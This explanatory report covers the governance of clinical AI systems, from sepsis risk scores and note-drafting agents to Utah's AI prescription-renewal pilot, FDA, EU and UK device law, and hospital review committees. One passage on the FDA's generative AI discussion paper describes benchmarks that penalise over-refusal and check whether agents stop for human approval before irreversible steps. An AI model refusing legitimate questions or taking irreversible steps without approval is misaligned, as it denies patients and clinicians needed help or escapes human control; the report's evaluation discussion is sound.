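# Governance of Clinical AI Systems from Development to Retirement

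## Clinical AI systems and the stages of their life

A clinical AI system is software that uses a learned model to inform, document or carry out part of a patient's care. "Learned" means the model was fitted to past data, such as patient records or labelled images, instead of having its rules written by hand. The developer builds the system and puts it on the market or into service. The deployer is the hospital or clinic that uses it on its own patients. Sometimes a hospital is both. Governance of these systems covers who may put one into use, what evidence they need, and what has to happen when it stops working well. The arrangements have to last for years because both hospitals and software change after the system is first used.

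### Four kinds of system

Risk scores have the longest history, since doctors have used cardiovascular risk calculators for decades. A newer score covers sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, an American vendor of electronic patient records, supplies it as part of the record. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model produces a number between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes for each patient in the emergency department or on a ward (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). A number above the hospital's threshold sets off an alert, which only draws attention to the patient; a nurse or doctor decides what to do. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs,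 nursing assessments and medication. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations, with a total of 731 hospitals, were using version 2.

IDx-DR goes further by diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, from images of the eye. The National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) describes it as the first autonomous medical AI device approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of drugs and medical devices. "Autonomous" means that the output is itself the diagnosis, whereas other tools advise a specialist who then makes one. A primary care practice can therefore screen patients who once needed an eye specialist, but no specialist is there to catch a wrong reading at that point.

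Generative tools draft text. One is Hyperscribe, made by Canvas Medical, another vendor of patient-record software. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes its four steps. Speech recognition turns the audio of a consultation into a transcript that labels each speaker. A language model then picks out what belongs in the patient's chart. The software converts each item into structured fields, with standard codes for diagnoses and drugs, and finally into an entry that the record can accept. Errors in drafted text differ from false alarms. One clinician praised a draft history whose only fault was that it attributed the psychiatric problems of the patient's father to the patient.

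One type of Hyperscribe entry creates a medication order. An update can turn a note-drafting tool into an agent, meaning a system that can take actions. Oracle's Clinical AI Agent was a tool for drafting notes until February 2026, when Oracle (2026) enabled it to draft orders for laboratory tests, imaging and prescriptions. A physician reviews and approves these orders. A month later, Oracle (2026) extended note drafting to emergency departments and inpatient wards.

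Utah is testing an agent that is meant to work with much less checking. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* excludes new prescriptions, controlled substances and changes of treatment. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner authorises every request. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. Strictly speaking, state and federal law do not allow software to handle prescriptions. Utah waived those requirements, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). By October the state had pilots with three more companies, Legion, Nolla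 and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

### The life stages and who acts in them

The simplest life-cycle model that the National Academy of Medicine reviewed has three stages and ends at deployment. Its own code, which is voluntary guidance, has five, and the last of them covers everything from the first day of use to removal. The academy describes the parties' responsibilities separately from the stages. Put together, the two accounts give roughly this division of work:

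| Stage | Work | Who mainly acts |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Settle the goal, the users and the measures of success, clinical and economic as well as statistical | Developer, with clinicians and patients |
| Data management | Gather, secure and check data; establish whether they represent the patients the system is for | Developer, often with hospitals' data |
| Development | Build and test a model, or buy one and adapt it to local conditions | Developer; regulator, where the law requires authorisation; hospital as buyer |
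| Implementation | Fit the system into daily work; try it on real data in a test environment before going live | Hospital and its clinicians, with the developer's support |
| Maintenance | Monitor results and collect feedback; correct the system, or remove it if it performs badly or nobody needs it | Hospital and developer; clinicians who report problems; regulator, for devices already in use |

This scheme has no separate stage for authorisation by a regulator. The academy treats regulation as something the developer plans for from the design stage onwards and the hospital checks when it buys the system. Whether a regulator is involved depends on whether the law counts the system as a medical device. That classification is based largely on the system's intended use, which is the purpose, users and patients that the developer states for it.

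The stages also depend on one another. During design, the developer and the clinicians choose the measures of success that a system has to meet before development can end. Hospitals need the same measures later to judge whether the system still works. If nobody decided at the start what a sepsis alert should improve, a hospital has no agreed way to tell three years later that the alert has stopped working.

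### The basic measures

Three main measures describe how accurately a system flags patients with a condition. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and it matters most to the nurse who answers the alerts.

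Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is as well as on the system. Wong and colleagues tested the Epic score on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, setting the threshold at each so that the score detected 60% of sepsis cases. Specificity was 96% at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 88% at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet 26% of flagged patients in Oregon had sepsis, compared with 20% in Cleveland, because sepsis was more common in Oregon (6.4% of encounters compared with 1.8%).

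Those figures count each encounter once. If every flagged score is counted separately, and treated as correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours, staff would have to check between 21 and 35 flags to find one true case. Both methods are legitimate, and a hospital comparing two products needs to know which one each developer used.

Discrimination is how well the scores rank patients with the condition above those without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A high AUROC can mislead because it does not depend on the alert threshold. Cleveland had the highest AUROC of the four, at 0.92, but four out of five patients flagged there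 did not have sepsis. *Transforming sepsis management* recommends reading the AUROC together with sensitivity and positive predictive value at the alert threshold clinicians would use.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the condition occurs. In a well-calibrated system, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have the condition. A system can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If a developer halved every risk predicted by a well-calibrated system, the order of the patients and the AUROC would stay the same, but every prediction would be too low.

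None of this fits a drafted note very well, because the same note can contain both correct and incorrect lines. Shah and colleagues had clinicians write criteria, weighted by clinical importance, for each of 823 cases, and scored Hyperscribe's drafts against them.

### Why one approval is not enough

An approval rests on tests of one version of a system on one set of patients, and the results may not hold at another hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of Epic's first sepsis model found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, a wider comparison, found that Epic's prediction tools performed worse in outside studies than in the company's own figures, and that their performance varied more.

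The second sepsis model is better, and this time the results were in line with the vendor's figures. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92. But performance still varied between sites, even though all four had tuned the model on their own past patients. It worked less well at specialist referral centres, where patients are more complex and sepsis more often begins after admission. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed more of its sepsis cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

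A model's inputs can fail even when the model stays the same. Epic advises against relying on the new score in a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available yet. At Michigan, 30% of encounters with sepsis met the sepsis criteria before a usable score was available, compared with 10% at Emory. How quickly each hospital draws and processes blood probably explains much of the difference. A slower laboratory would lengthen the wait for a usable score without any change to the software. Such changes, whether in the data, the patients or the relationship between inputs and outcomes, are called drift when they alter performance.

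Then the software changes. Shah and colleagues compared seven versions of Hyperscribe on the same cases. Across the first four, in which the engineers reworked prompts and data structures, the median score stayed between 83% and 84%. The fifth version changed the underlying language models, which come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the median rose to 95%. This benefited Canvas Medical's customers, but the largest change in quality came from a component that neither the hospital nor the developer had built, and nothing guarantees that the next such change will be an improvement.

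People also adapt to these systems. In Wong and colleagues' study, the definition of sepsis depended partly on whether clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. As they point out, an alert may prompt those orders, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. They found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the new model went live, which is evidence against a large effect, though every site had already been using alerts from the old model.

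Clinicians can also adapt in the opposite way, by coming to trust the output too much. The National Academy of Medicine calls their manual review a weak safeguard because busy people will not check every draft note or suggestion with the same care. It concludes that hospitals should judge a tool's error rate without assuming that a clinician will catch the errors. This matters for products whose safety case depends on a physician approving every order, since the physician may read each order closely in the first week but may approve them out of habit by the thousandth.

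### Evaluation and governance

Evaluation measures how well a system performs at one time. Governance is the standing set of rules for using those measurements, and it has three parts. Decision rights determine who may buy a system, switch it on, change it, restrict it or switch it off. Required evidence is what those people must have before they decide. Duties to act define what a named person must do after a bad result, and how soon.

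Shah and colleagues also distinguish a single test from continuous management, but from the developer's side. In their scheme, user complaints lead to engineering changes, and each change must pass a test on the full set of cases before release. Over about three months, error reports fell from 79% of user feedback to 30%. The sample is small (107 comments from early adopters), and several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, but the study shows such a cycle in operation. A hospital also needs to be able to stop using a product that its developer is still improving.

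The wider literature is also thinnest here. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and concluded that trustworthiness is a property of a system's whole life, not something a developer achieves once. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring after deployment, but they agreed little on which results should trigger action or what the action should be, and they offered little mature evidence from systems in routine care. Because the reviews share some sources, their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement among 25 independent reviews would be.

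In the first five months of the Utah pilot, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, Fierce Healthcare reports. The agreement figure rises to 97% if a case counts as sound when either the first or a second physician accepted it, a rule that can only raise the figure. The physicians were Doctronic's own, and the state has begun an independent review.

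The 91% agreement rate is an evaluation result, but deciding whether it is high enough to stop checking every prescription, and who makes that decision, is a matter of governance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy receives monthly reports and may require modifications if it sees risks, though it is not obliged to. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board demanded that the pilot stop immediately and complained that it had learned of the arrangement only after the system was live. Officials replied that they vet each company's safety plan thoroughly, and later set up a joint working group with the board. A higher agreement rate would not have settled the dispute, which was about who should have had a say before the first prescription went out.

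## Medical device law and the duties it places on developers and hospitals

Developers cannusually count on a waiver like the one Doctronic received in Utah. If the law classes their system as a medical device above the lowest risk class, they generally have to submit evidence to a regulator or, in Europe, an independent assessor. When software falls outside device law, the hospital that buys it may be the first outsider to examine it closely.

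### When software is a device in the United States

American law treats software as a device if its developer intends it for diagnosing, treating, preventing, curing or mitigating disease. Congress narrowed that definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists what Congress excluded: software for running a health care facility, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle, for keeping patient records, and for storing or displaying data. Congress also excluded some clinical decision support, meaning software that advises on a patient's care. The limits of that last exclusion have been hard to define, and the FDA published draft interpretations in 2017 and 2019 and final ones in 2022 and January 2026.

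Under the current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), decision support escapes device law only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from a sensor.
- It works with medical information of the kind clinicians exchange about a patient, or with sources such as clinical guidelines and published studies.
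- It supports a health care professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that nobody has to rely primarily on the software.

The condition on signals covers imaging AI and some software that only reads the patient's record. The FDA counts a single laboratory blood glucose result as medical information, but it counts repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, along with hourly heart rate and oxygen readings. Routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters generally do not form a pattern.

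Software that advises clinicians can also count as a device if its advice is urgent. A tool that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can stay outside FDA oversight. If the same tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which grows when a clinician has no time to consider anything else. Its examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis and sends an alert. That description fits scores like Epic's, even though staff still make the decision. The FDA's guidance is not binding, however, and a developer may argue for another reading of the statute.

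Software that returns a single diagnosis or treatment normally fails the condition on recommendations, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency's examples include a tool that suggests one approved antibiotic, and a tool that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a recommended diagnosis. If the summary tool also analysed the image, the FDA would regulate it. This policy is weaker than a statutory exemption because the FDA can withdraw it without an act of Congress.

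Developers who want the exemption have to disclose a good deal about their software. The FDA recommends that they describe the inputs, the data behind the model and the validation results in plain language. It also recommends that the software's output identify missing or unexpected values. In one FDA example, a tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and clearly named its users and purpose. The tool is still a device because the developer did not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up and independence of the test data, or the variables that drove each recommendation. If a vendor calls its decision support exempt, a hospital considering buying it can ask for this information, which the vendor should be able to provide.

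A single product can contain device functions and exempt ones, so an update can change its legal status. The ordering function that Oracle added to its note-drafting agent needs its own legal analysis, regardless of whether note drafting is exempt. Software that advises patients instead of professionals does not qualify for the decision support exemption.

The boundary of FDA regulation influences what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises such companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Many firms limit their products to administrative tasks until the agency explains what it expects. Hospitals may therefore first use generative AI in products that no device regulator has reviewed.

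### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). The class largely determines the route to market.

Most AI devices are class II and take the 510(k) route. The developer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technological characteristics and performance to one already legally on sale. The developer does not have to show that patients fare better when a hospital uses the system, so clearance should not be read as evidence that they do.

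A low- or moderate-risk device with no predecessor can use the De Novo route. The FDA then creates a new device type, usually with "special controls", which are conditions that every later product of that type must also meet. Later developers can use the De Novo device as the comparison for a 510(k). IDx-DR, the autonomous test for diabetic retinopathy, came to market through De Novo in 2018. The FDA placed software that analyses video from a swallowed capsule camera in class II in December 2023 and wrote the classification into its regulations on 30 November 2026, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). The special controls for this software address algorithm failure and false positives, among other risks.

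Premarket approval (PMA) is for class III devices and requires clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Few AI systems have needed it. The Congressional Research Service put the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450 in June 2026, most of them cleared through 510(k) and most in radiology, cardiology or neurology. A health department spokesperson has since told MedTech Dive that the total is above 1,500.

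Authorisation brings continuing duties. Device makers must register, report adverse events and run a quality system. A significant change to the product ordinarily needs a new submission, unless the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan that covers it.

### The draft guidance on the whole life of a device

These routes suit products that change little after sale. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for AI devices. Its recommendations follow the stages of a product's life from design to use, according to *FDA Issues Draft Lifecycle Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. For development, the FDA wants a risk assessment, an account of how the developer collected and managed its data, and a description of the model. For validation, it wants to know how the developer kept and used the test data. It also wants the developer to describe the finished device, its user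 interface and its labelling, and to prepare a summary for the public.

Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* identifies the expectations that go furthest beyond ordinary device practice: testing across representative populations, addressing bias from the start, and monitoring for drift after sale. A hospital would benefit most from the labelling and the public summary, which could show whether the developer tested the system on patients like its own.

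The FDA put the document on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026, to be finished if resources allowed, MedTech Dive reported. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists it among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, alongside a first draft of guidance on generative AI. It was still a draft in October 2026, so developers can treat it as a good indication of what reviewers will ask but not as a requirement.

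### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The health department told MedTech Dive that no generative AI device has FDA authorisation. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to an UpDoc product, cleared in December 2025, that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. Both statements may be true, since Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

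On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA adds that it is not communicating even proposed expectations, and that it has not addressed whether existing law would allow the approaches the paper describes.

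#### Two axes of risk

The FDA proposes to judge each function of a generative AI medical device by how independently it acts and how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence. A function may provide information without directing anyone, as a long-term cardiovascular risk score does; provide information that directs an action, such as firm advice to seek emergency care; act under a professional's supervision; or act alone. The potential harm ranges from limited to severe. For example, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously starting the orders for clot-dissolving treatment in a stroke.

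Software that only provides information can still rank high. Innolitics reports that the FDA ranks advice on adjusting basal insulin, or on whether chest pain needs an emergency department visit, well above advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive. The agency may also rank functions for patients higher, since patients are less able to spot an error. It would assess a chatbot over whole, realistic conversations, because one that starts with general information can end in instructions.

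The FDA has not categorized the three systems below, which are already in use or on trial. The categories given here come from applying the FDA's definitions.

| Tool | Independence | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert, such as Epic's score | Informational but action-directing: the alert calls a nurse or doctor to the patient | Severe if a missed case delays treatment; a false alarm mostly costs staff time |
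| Oracle's agent, drafting orders | Action-taking under supervision: a physician approves each order | Small for an unnecessary routine blood test, severe for a wrong drug or dose |
| Doctronic's prescription renewals | Supervised in the first phase, close to fully autonomous once physicians check only a random sample | Depends on the drug; Utah limits it by excluding new prescriptions and controlled substances |

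The paper does not apply to the sepsis score, which is not generative, but the score shows that a tool that takes no action can still rank near the top of the harm axis. Doctronic's system is more awkward for a regulator because it becomes more independent with each phase, even if nobody changes the software, as physicians check fewer prescriptions.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the axes of the FDA's grid with ISO 14971, the standard for device risk management, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The match is loose because independence affects whether anyone catches a wrong output but does not measure how often outputs are wrong. A poor tool under close supervision may cause more harm than an excellent one working alone. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists other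 gaps. The FDA does not explain which generative functions are devices, how the grid relates to classes I to III, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

#### Benchmarking, then clinical confirmation

Developers usually test software on a representative sample of its inputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA doubts this is practical for a system that accepts any question in any wording. The agency therefore borrows from how medicine assesses doctors, who pass examinations and then work under supervision without being tested on every case they might meet.

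The examination consists of standard benchmark tests, run away from patients, on the finished product as hospitals or patients would use it. A good score for the underlying language model would not be enough. Innolitics lists ten elements, and the developer would choose among them based on intended use and risk. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within scope and admitting uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill, including calculating doses and gathering information. The others cover consistency when the user rephrases a question, performance across patient groups, and, for agents, behaviour such as stopping for human approval before an irreversible step. A system would also lose marks for excessive caution, such as sending everyone to the emergency department or refusing questions it should answer.

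Clinical confirmation follows, in one of five forms of rising rigour:

1. The developer runs the device on past patients' data.
2. A hospital runs a silent trial, in which the device works on live data but its output stays hidden from those giving care.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
5. The developer conducts a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

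The FDA does not expect a prospective study for every device. For questions with no single right answer, it suggests comparing the output with the consensus of a clinical panel or with the performance of a median clinician. These standards could give quite different results, and the second would accept a tool no better than the median clinician.

Lenz considers much of this the familiar verification and validation of device law under new names. She also finds that a step is missing, because a developer sets its pass marks from design requirements it wrote earlier, and the FDA has not explained how to write those requirements for a product whose outputs vary.

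#### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The most consequential idea in the paper, which the FDA is considering, is to accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks at authorisation if the developer monitors the device more closely afterwards. Monitoring could mean repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift.

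Innolitics, a consultancy that helps developers obtain clearance, has lobbied for this since 2024. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version of the model and one test population, both fixed months before launch, while monitoring can detect failures that nobody predicted. Its clients would also save money. The technical point is still sound. Hyperscribe's scores, for example, changed most when its developer switched the underlying language models. But monitoring detects a failure only after patients have been exposed to it, and only if someone is checking for failures.

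There are also legal obstacles. Lenz points out that the FDA's quality rules require new verification when a design changes, but a generative system can drift without any discrete change. She also recalls that the agency has previously offered to accept data gathered after sale in place of some earlier evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices in use. A pilot called TEMPO already lets some companies collect real-world data on digital health products without premarket authorisation. MedTech Dive names Limbic, whose AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone, as one participant.

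It remains unsettled who should do the monitoring. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA asked how developers, clinicians, health care institutions and professional societies should share this work. The agency also asked whether the makers of foundation models, the large general models that many products run on, should file confidential information with it. It received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

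### The European Union: two laws for one product

The EU applies two laws to most medical AI. One of these, the Medical Device Regulation, sets requirements for safety and clinical performance. It puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or death. A sepsis alert would therefore be classified towards the top of the range. A notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state, must assess any product in class IIa or above before it is sold.

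The AI Act of 2024 builds on that classification. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. Most diagnostic and treatment software meets that test. The Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk.

Developers of high-risk systems, whom the Act calls providers, must have a risk management system, control the quality and representativeness of training and test data, keep technical documentation, and design the system to log events automatically and allow effective human oversight. They must also achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and monitor the product after sale. The Act lets them combine this work with the documentation and assessment that device law already requires, so that one notified body can assess compliance with both laws.

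Hospitals also have duties as deployers. This is a larger change, because the Medical Device Regulation mostly addresses those who make and sell devices. A hospital must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system and keep the logs for at least six months. If it sees a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider. It must also inform staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

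These high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but a 2026 amendment to the Act moved the date to 2 August 2028.

Developers want a bigger change than a delay. MedTech Europe, their trade association, argues that device law already requires risk management, clinical evidence and post-market surveillance, and that a second law adds cost without improving safety. Companies have to reconcile two sets of definitions, and they depend on notified bodies that need a further designation for AI. These demands are hardest on small firms, and some products may reach European patients late or not at all.

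In December 2025 the Commission took up much of this argument in a proposal to revise device law. The proposal would move medical devices to another section of the AI Act's annex, so the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could later write equivalent rules into device law. The European Parliament and the member states in the Council must agree to the proposal before it takes effect, and until then developers and hospitals have to plan for August 2028.

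Those who want to keep devices under the Act reply that device law has no comparable detail on training data, logging or human oversight, and that patients would lose definite protections in exchange for rules that nobody has written. The industry's complaint about duplicated paperwork is well founded, but it concerns providers. Moving devices out of the Act's direct scope would also remove the duties of deployers such as hospitals, which duplicate very little in device law. Legislators could merge the two assessments and keep hospitals' duties in the Act.

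### The United Kingdom: older rules under review

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under regulations from 2002, which derive from EU directives that the EU has since replaced. Under these regulations, much decision support software falls into class I, where developers declare their own compliance without an outside assessment. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) intends to move more software into higher classes. It has already tightened the rules on post-market surveillance, which since June 2025 have required developers to collect and act on safety data more systematically.

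The MHRA opened the AI Airlock in 2024 to find out where the existing rules are hard to apply to AI. In this regulatory sandbox, developers, the regulator and the National Health Service (NHS) work through the problems of real products together. Taking part does not authorise a product for sale. The first round looked at errors in generated text and ways of explaining outputs to clinicians. One project, from the company Newton's Tree, examined how to detect falling performance in products that hospitals already use.

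In September 2025 the MHRA announced a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, chaired by Alastair Denniston, an eye specialist and professor of regulatory science. The agency asked it for recommendations on a new framework, due in 2026. Its remit includes how to divide responsibility between developers, health care organisations and individual clinicians, a question British device law barely addresses.

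Hospitals in England have one firm obligation that comes from NHS information standards rather than device law. DCB0160 requires an organisation that deploys health software to appoint a qualified clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case before going live. A companion standard, DCB0129, puts similar duties on the developer. Both apply to health IT generally, so they can cover a system that is not a medical device.

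### The American duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money, as nearly every American hospital does. A 2024 rule applies it to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers anything a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, from a machine-learning model to a paper flowchart, whether or not the FDA regards it as a device.

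Since May 2025, the rule has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that using each of these tools leads to discrimination. Both duties continue for as long as the hospital uses the tool.

Using a listed variable such as age is not unlawful in itself. Epic's sepsis score takes age into account for good clinical reasons, but a hospital that uses the score should know this and be able to show what it did about the risk of discrimination. What counts as a reasonable effort depends on circumstances such as the hospital's size and resources and what the developer told it. A model can also treat groups differently without using any listed variable, for example by learning from past spending on care. The duty to identify listed variables does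 not cover this, and a hospital that only checks lists of inputs will miss it, but the general ban on discrimination still applies.

### What the product standards contribute

Device laws set goals and leave much of the method to technical standards. Most of these standards are formally voluntary, but regulators and notified bodies rely on them heavily.

A developer that follows ISO 13485, a standard for quality management systems, controls its designs, documents and suppliers, investigates complaints and corrects the causes of faults. The FDA built the standard into its own quality rules, effective February 2026. A certificate is evidence of orderly procedures but not much evidence of how well a particular model predicts.

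ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires the developer to identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, reduce the risks and judge whether those that remain are acceptable. The developer must revisit these estimates when information arrives from the device's use. If a hospital never reports that nurses have begun to ignore an alert, the developer will go on estimating risk as if they respond to it.

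IEC 62304 covers the software's life cycle, from requirements and testing to maintenance and the handling of known problems. The edition long in use grades software by the injury a failure could cause and requires more documentation for higher grades. It also has rules for components that the developer did not build under the standard. A language model from an outside company fits that description, but the rules were written for conventional software libraries, which change only when somebody installs a new version.

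None of these three was written for machine learning. In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published ten principles of good machine learning practice that partly address this. The principles call for developers to keep training and test data separate, use data that represent the intended patients, and test under clinically relevant conditions. Developers should also assess how well the clinician and the software perform together, rather than the model alone, and monitor models in use. The principles contain no numerical thresholds, so two developers could both follow them and reach very different standards of accuracy.

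### What device law leaves to hospitals

A device authorisation covers a product and its intended use. It does not establish whether the product suits a particular hospital's patients, or where that hospital should set an adjustable alert threshold. The health systems that Wong and colleagues studied needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases, so no regulator could have set one threshold that suited them all. The AI Act will require European hospitals to monitor high-risk systems, but it does not specify how far a system's performance must fall before they should switch it off.

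Responsibility for upkeep is also unsettled in practice. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but "that's not always happening". She thinks hospitals should vet the products and use them responsibly.

No regulator reviews exempt software, and device law is poorly suited to models that hospitals build for themselves. The EU lets hospitals make devices for their own patients under certain conditions, including having a quality system and justifying that no equivalent product on the market meets the need. In the United States, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he opposes both regulating these models as commercial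 devices and leaving them unregulated. Until Congress acts, a hospital that builds its own sepsis model has to decide how much evidence to require from its data scientists.

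## Who decides inside a hospital: committees, inventories and risk tiers

University of Wisconsin Health began using AI before it had a central body to oversee the tools. Each early tool had its own working group of doctors, data scientists and IT staff, who checked the model and integrated it into care. These groups could act quickly, but nobody had an overview of all the models. The health system then set up a central committee that receives every request and appoints a sub-committee for each tool, as Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) describe in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*. Such a committee decides how much evidence the hospital wants before using a tool on its own patients, which device law leaves open.

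### From request to review date

If the head of an emergency department wants a sepsis alert, under the FAIR-AI framework she becomes its "business owner", the leader accountable for it. Wells, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), who work for a large health system in the American south-east and midwest, present the framework in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*.

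The person proposing a tool starts by filling in an intake form. She describes the problem it should solve, how staff will use it, the expected benefits, the worst possible outcome, any published or unpublished evidence, and whether the FDA has authorised it. The hospital also enters the tool in its inventory, a single catalogue of its AI systems that shows who must review and monitor each one. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that the hospital keep its own record of the version it is running, even if the vendor keeps one.

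A data scientist then goes through ten screening questions. If every answer is reassuring, the tool is low-risk and needs no further AI review. The sepsis alert supports diagnosis, so it fails the screening and moves to an in-depth review of 16 questions. These cover its regulatory status, its performance in different groups of patients, the need for a local test, and whether it acts without human review. One high-risk answer makes the tool high-risk, and a tool gets one if it appears to meet the FDA's definition of a device but has no authorisation. The FDA counts sepsis alerts as devices, so an unauthorised alert would go to the governance committee however accurate it was.

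The committee can let the hospital use the tool under high-risk conditions, limit it to a pilot or research study, or refuse it. If the tool goes ahead, the owner and the data scientists write a monitoring plan. The owner must regularly confirm that staff still use the tool for its approved purpose, that the data and workflow have not changed substantially, that the benefits are appearing, and that no new risks or regulations have come up. High-risk tools also need a plain-language label and repeated training for users.

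FAIR-AI does not set an interval between reviews. *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* (Cary, Russell and colleagues, 2026) suggests reviews at 30 and 90 days and then every quarter. The person who asked for the tool also certifies that it works, which is more awkward than the missing interval. FAIR-AI partly makes up for this by requiring a way to evaluate each risk that the original review found.

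### Who sits on the committee and what it can stop

The medical school's vice dean for data science and a senior hospital quality officer co-chair Duke Health's Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight Committee. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists the other members as the heads of the subcommittees on regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring, along with leaders from innovation and nursing. Wisconsin's committee includes a law professor and staff from the office for diversity, equity and inclusion.

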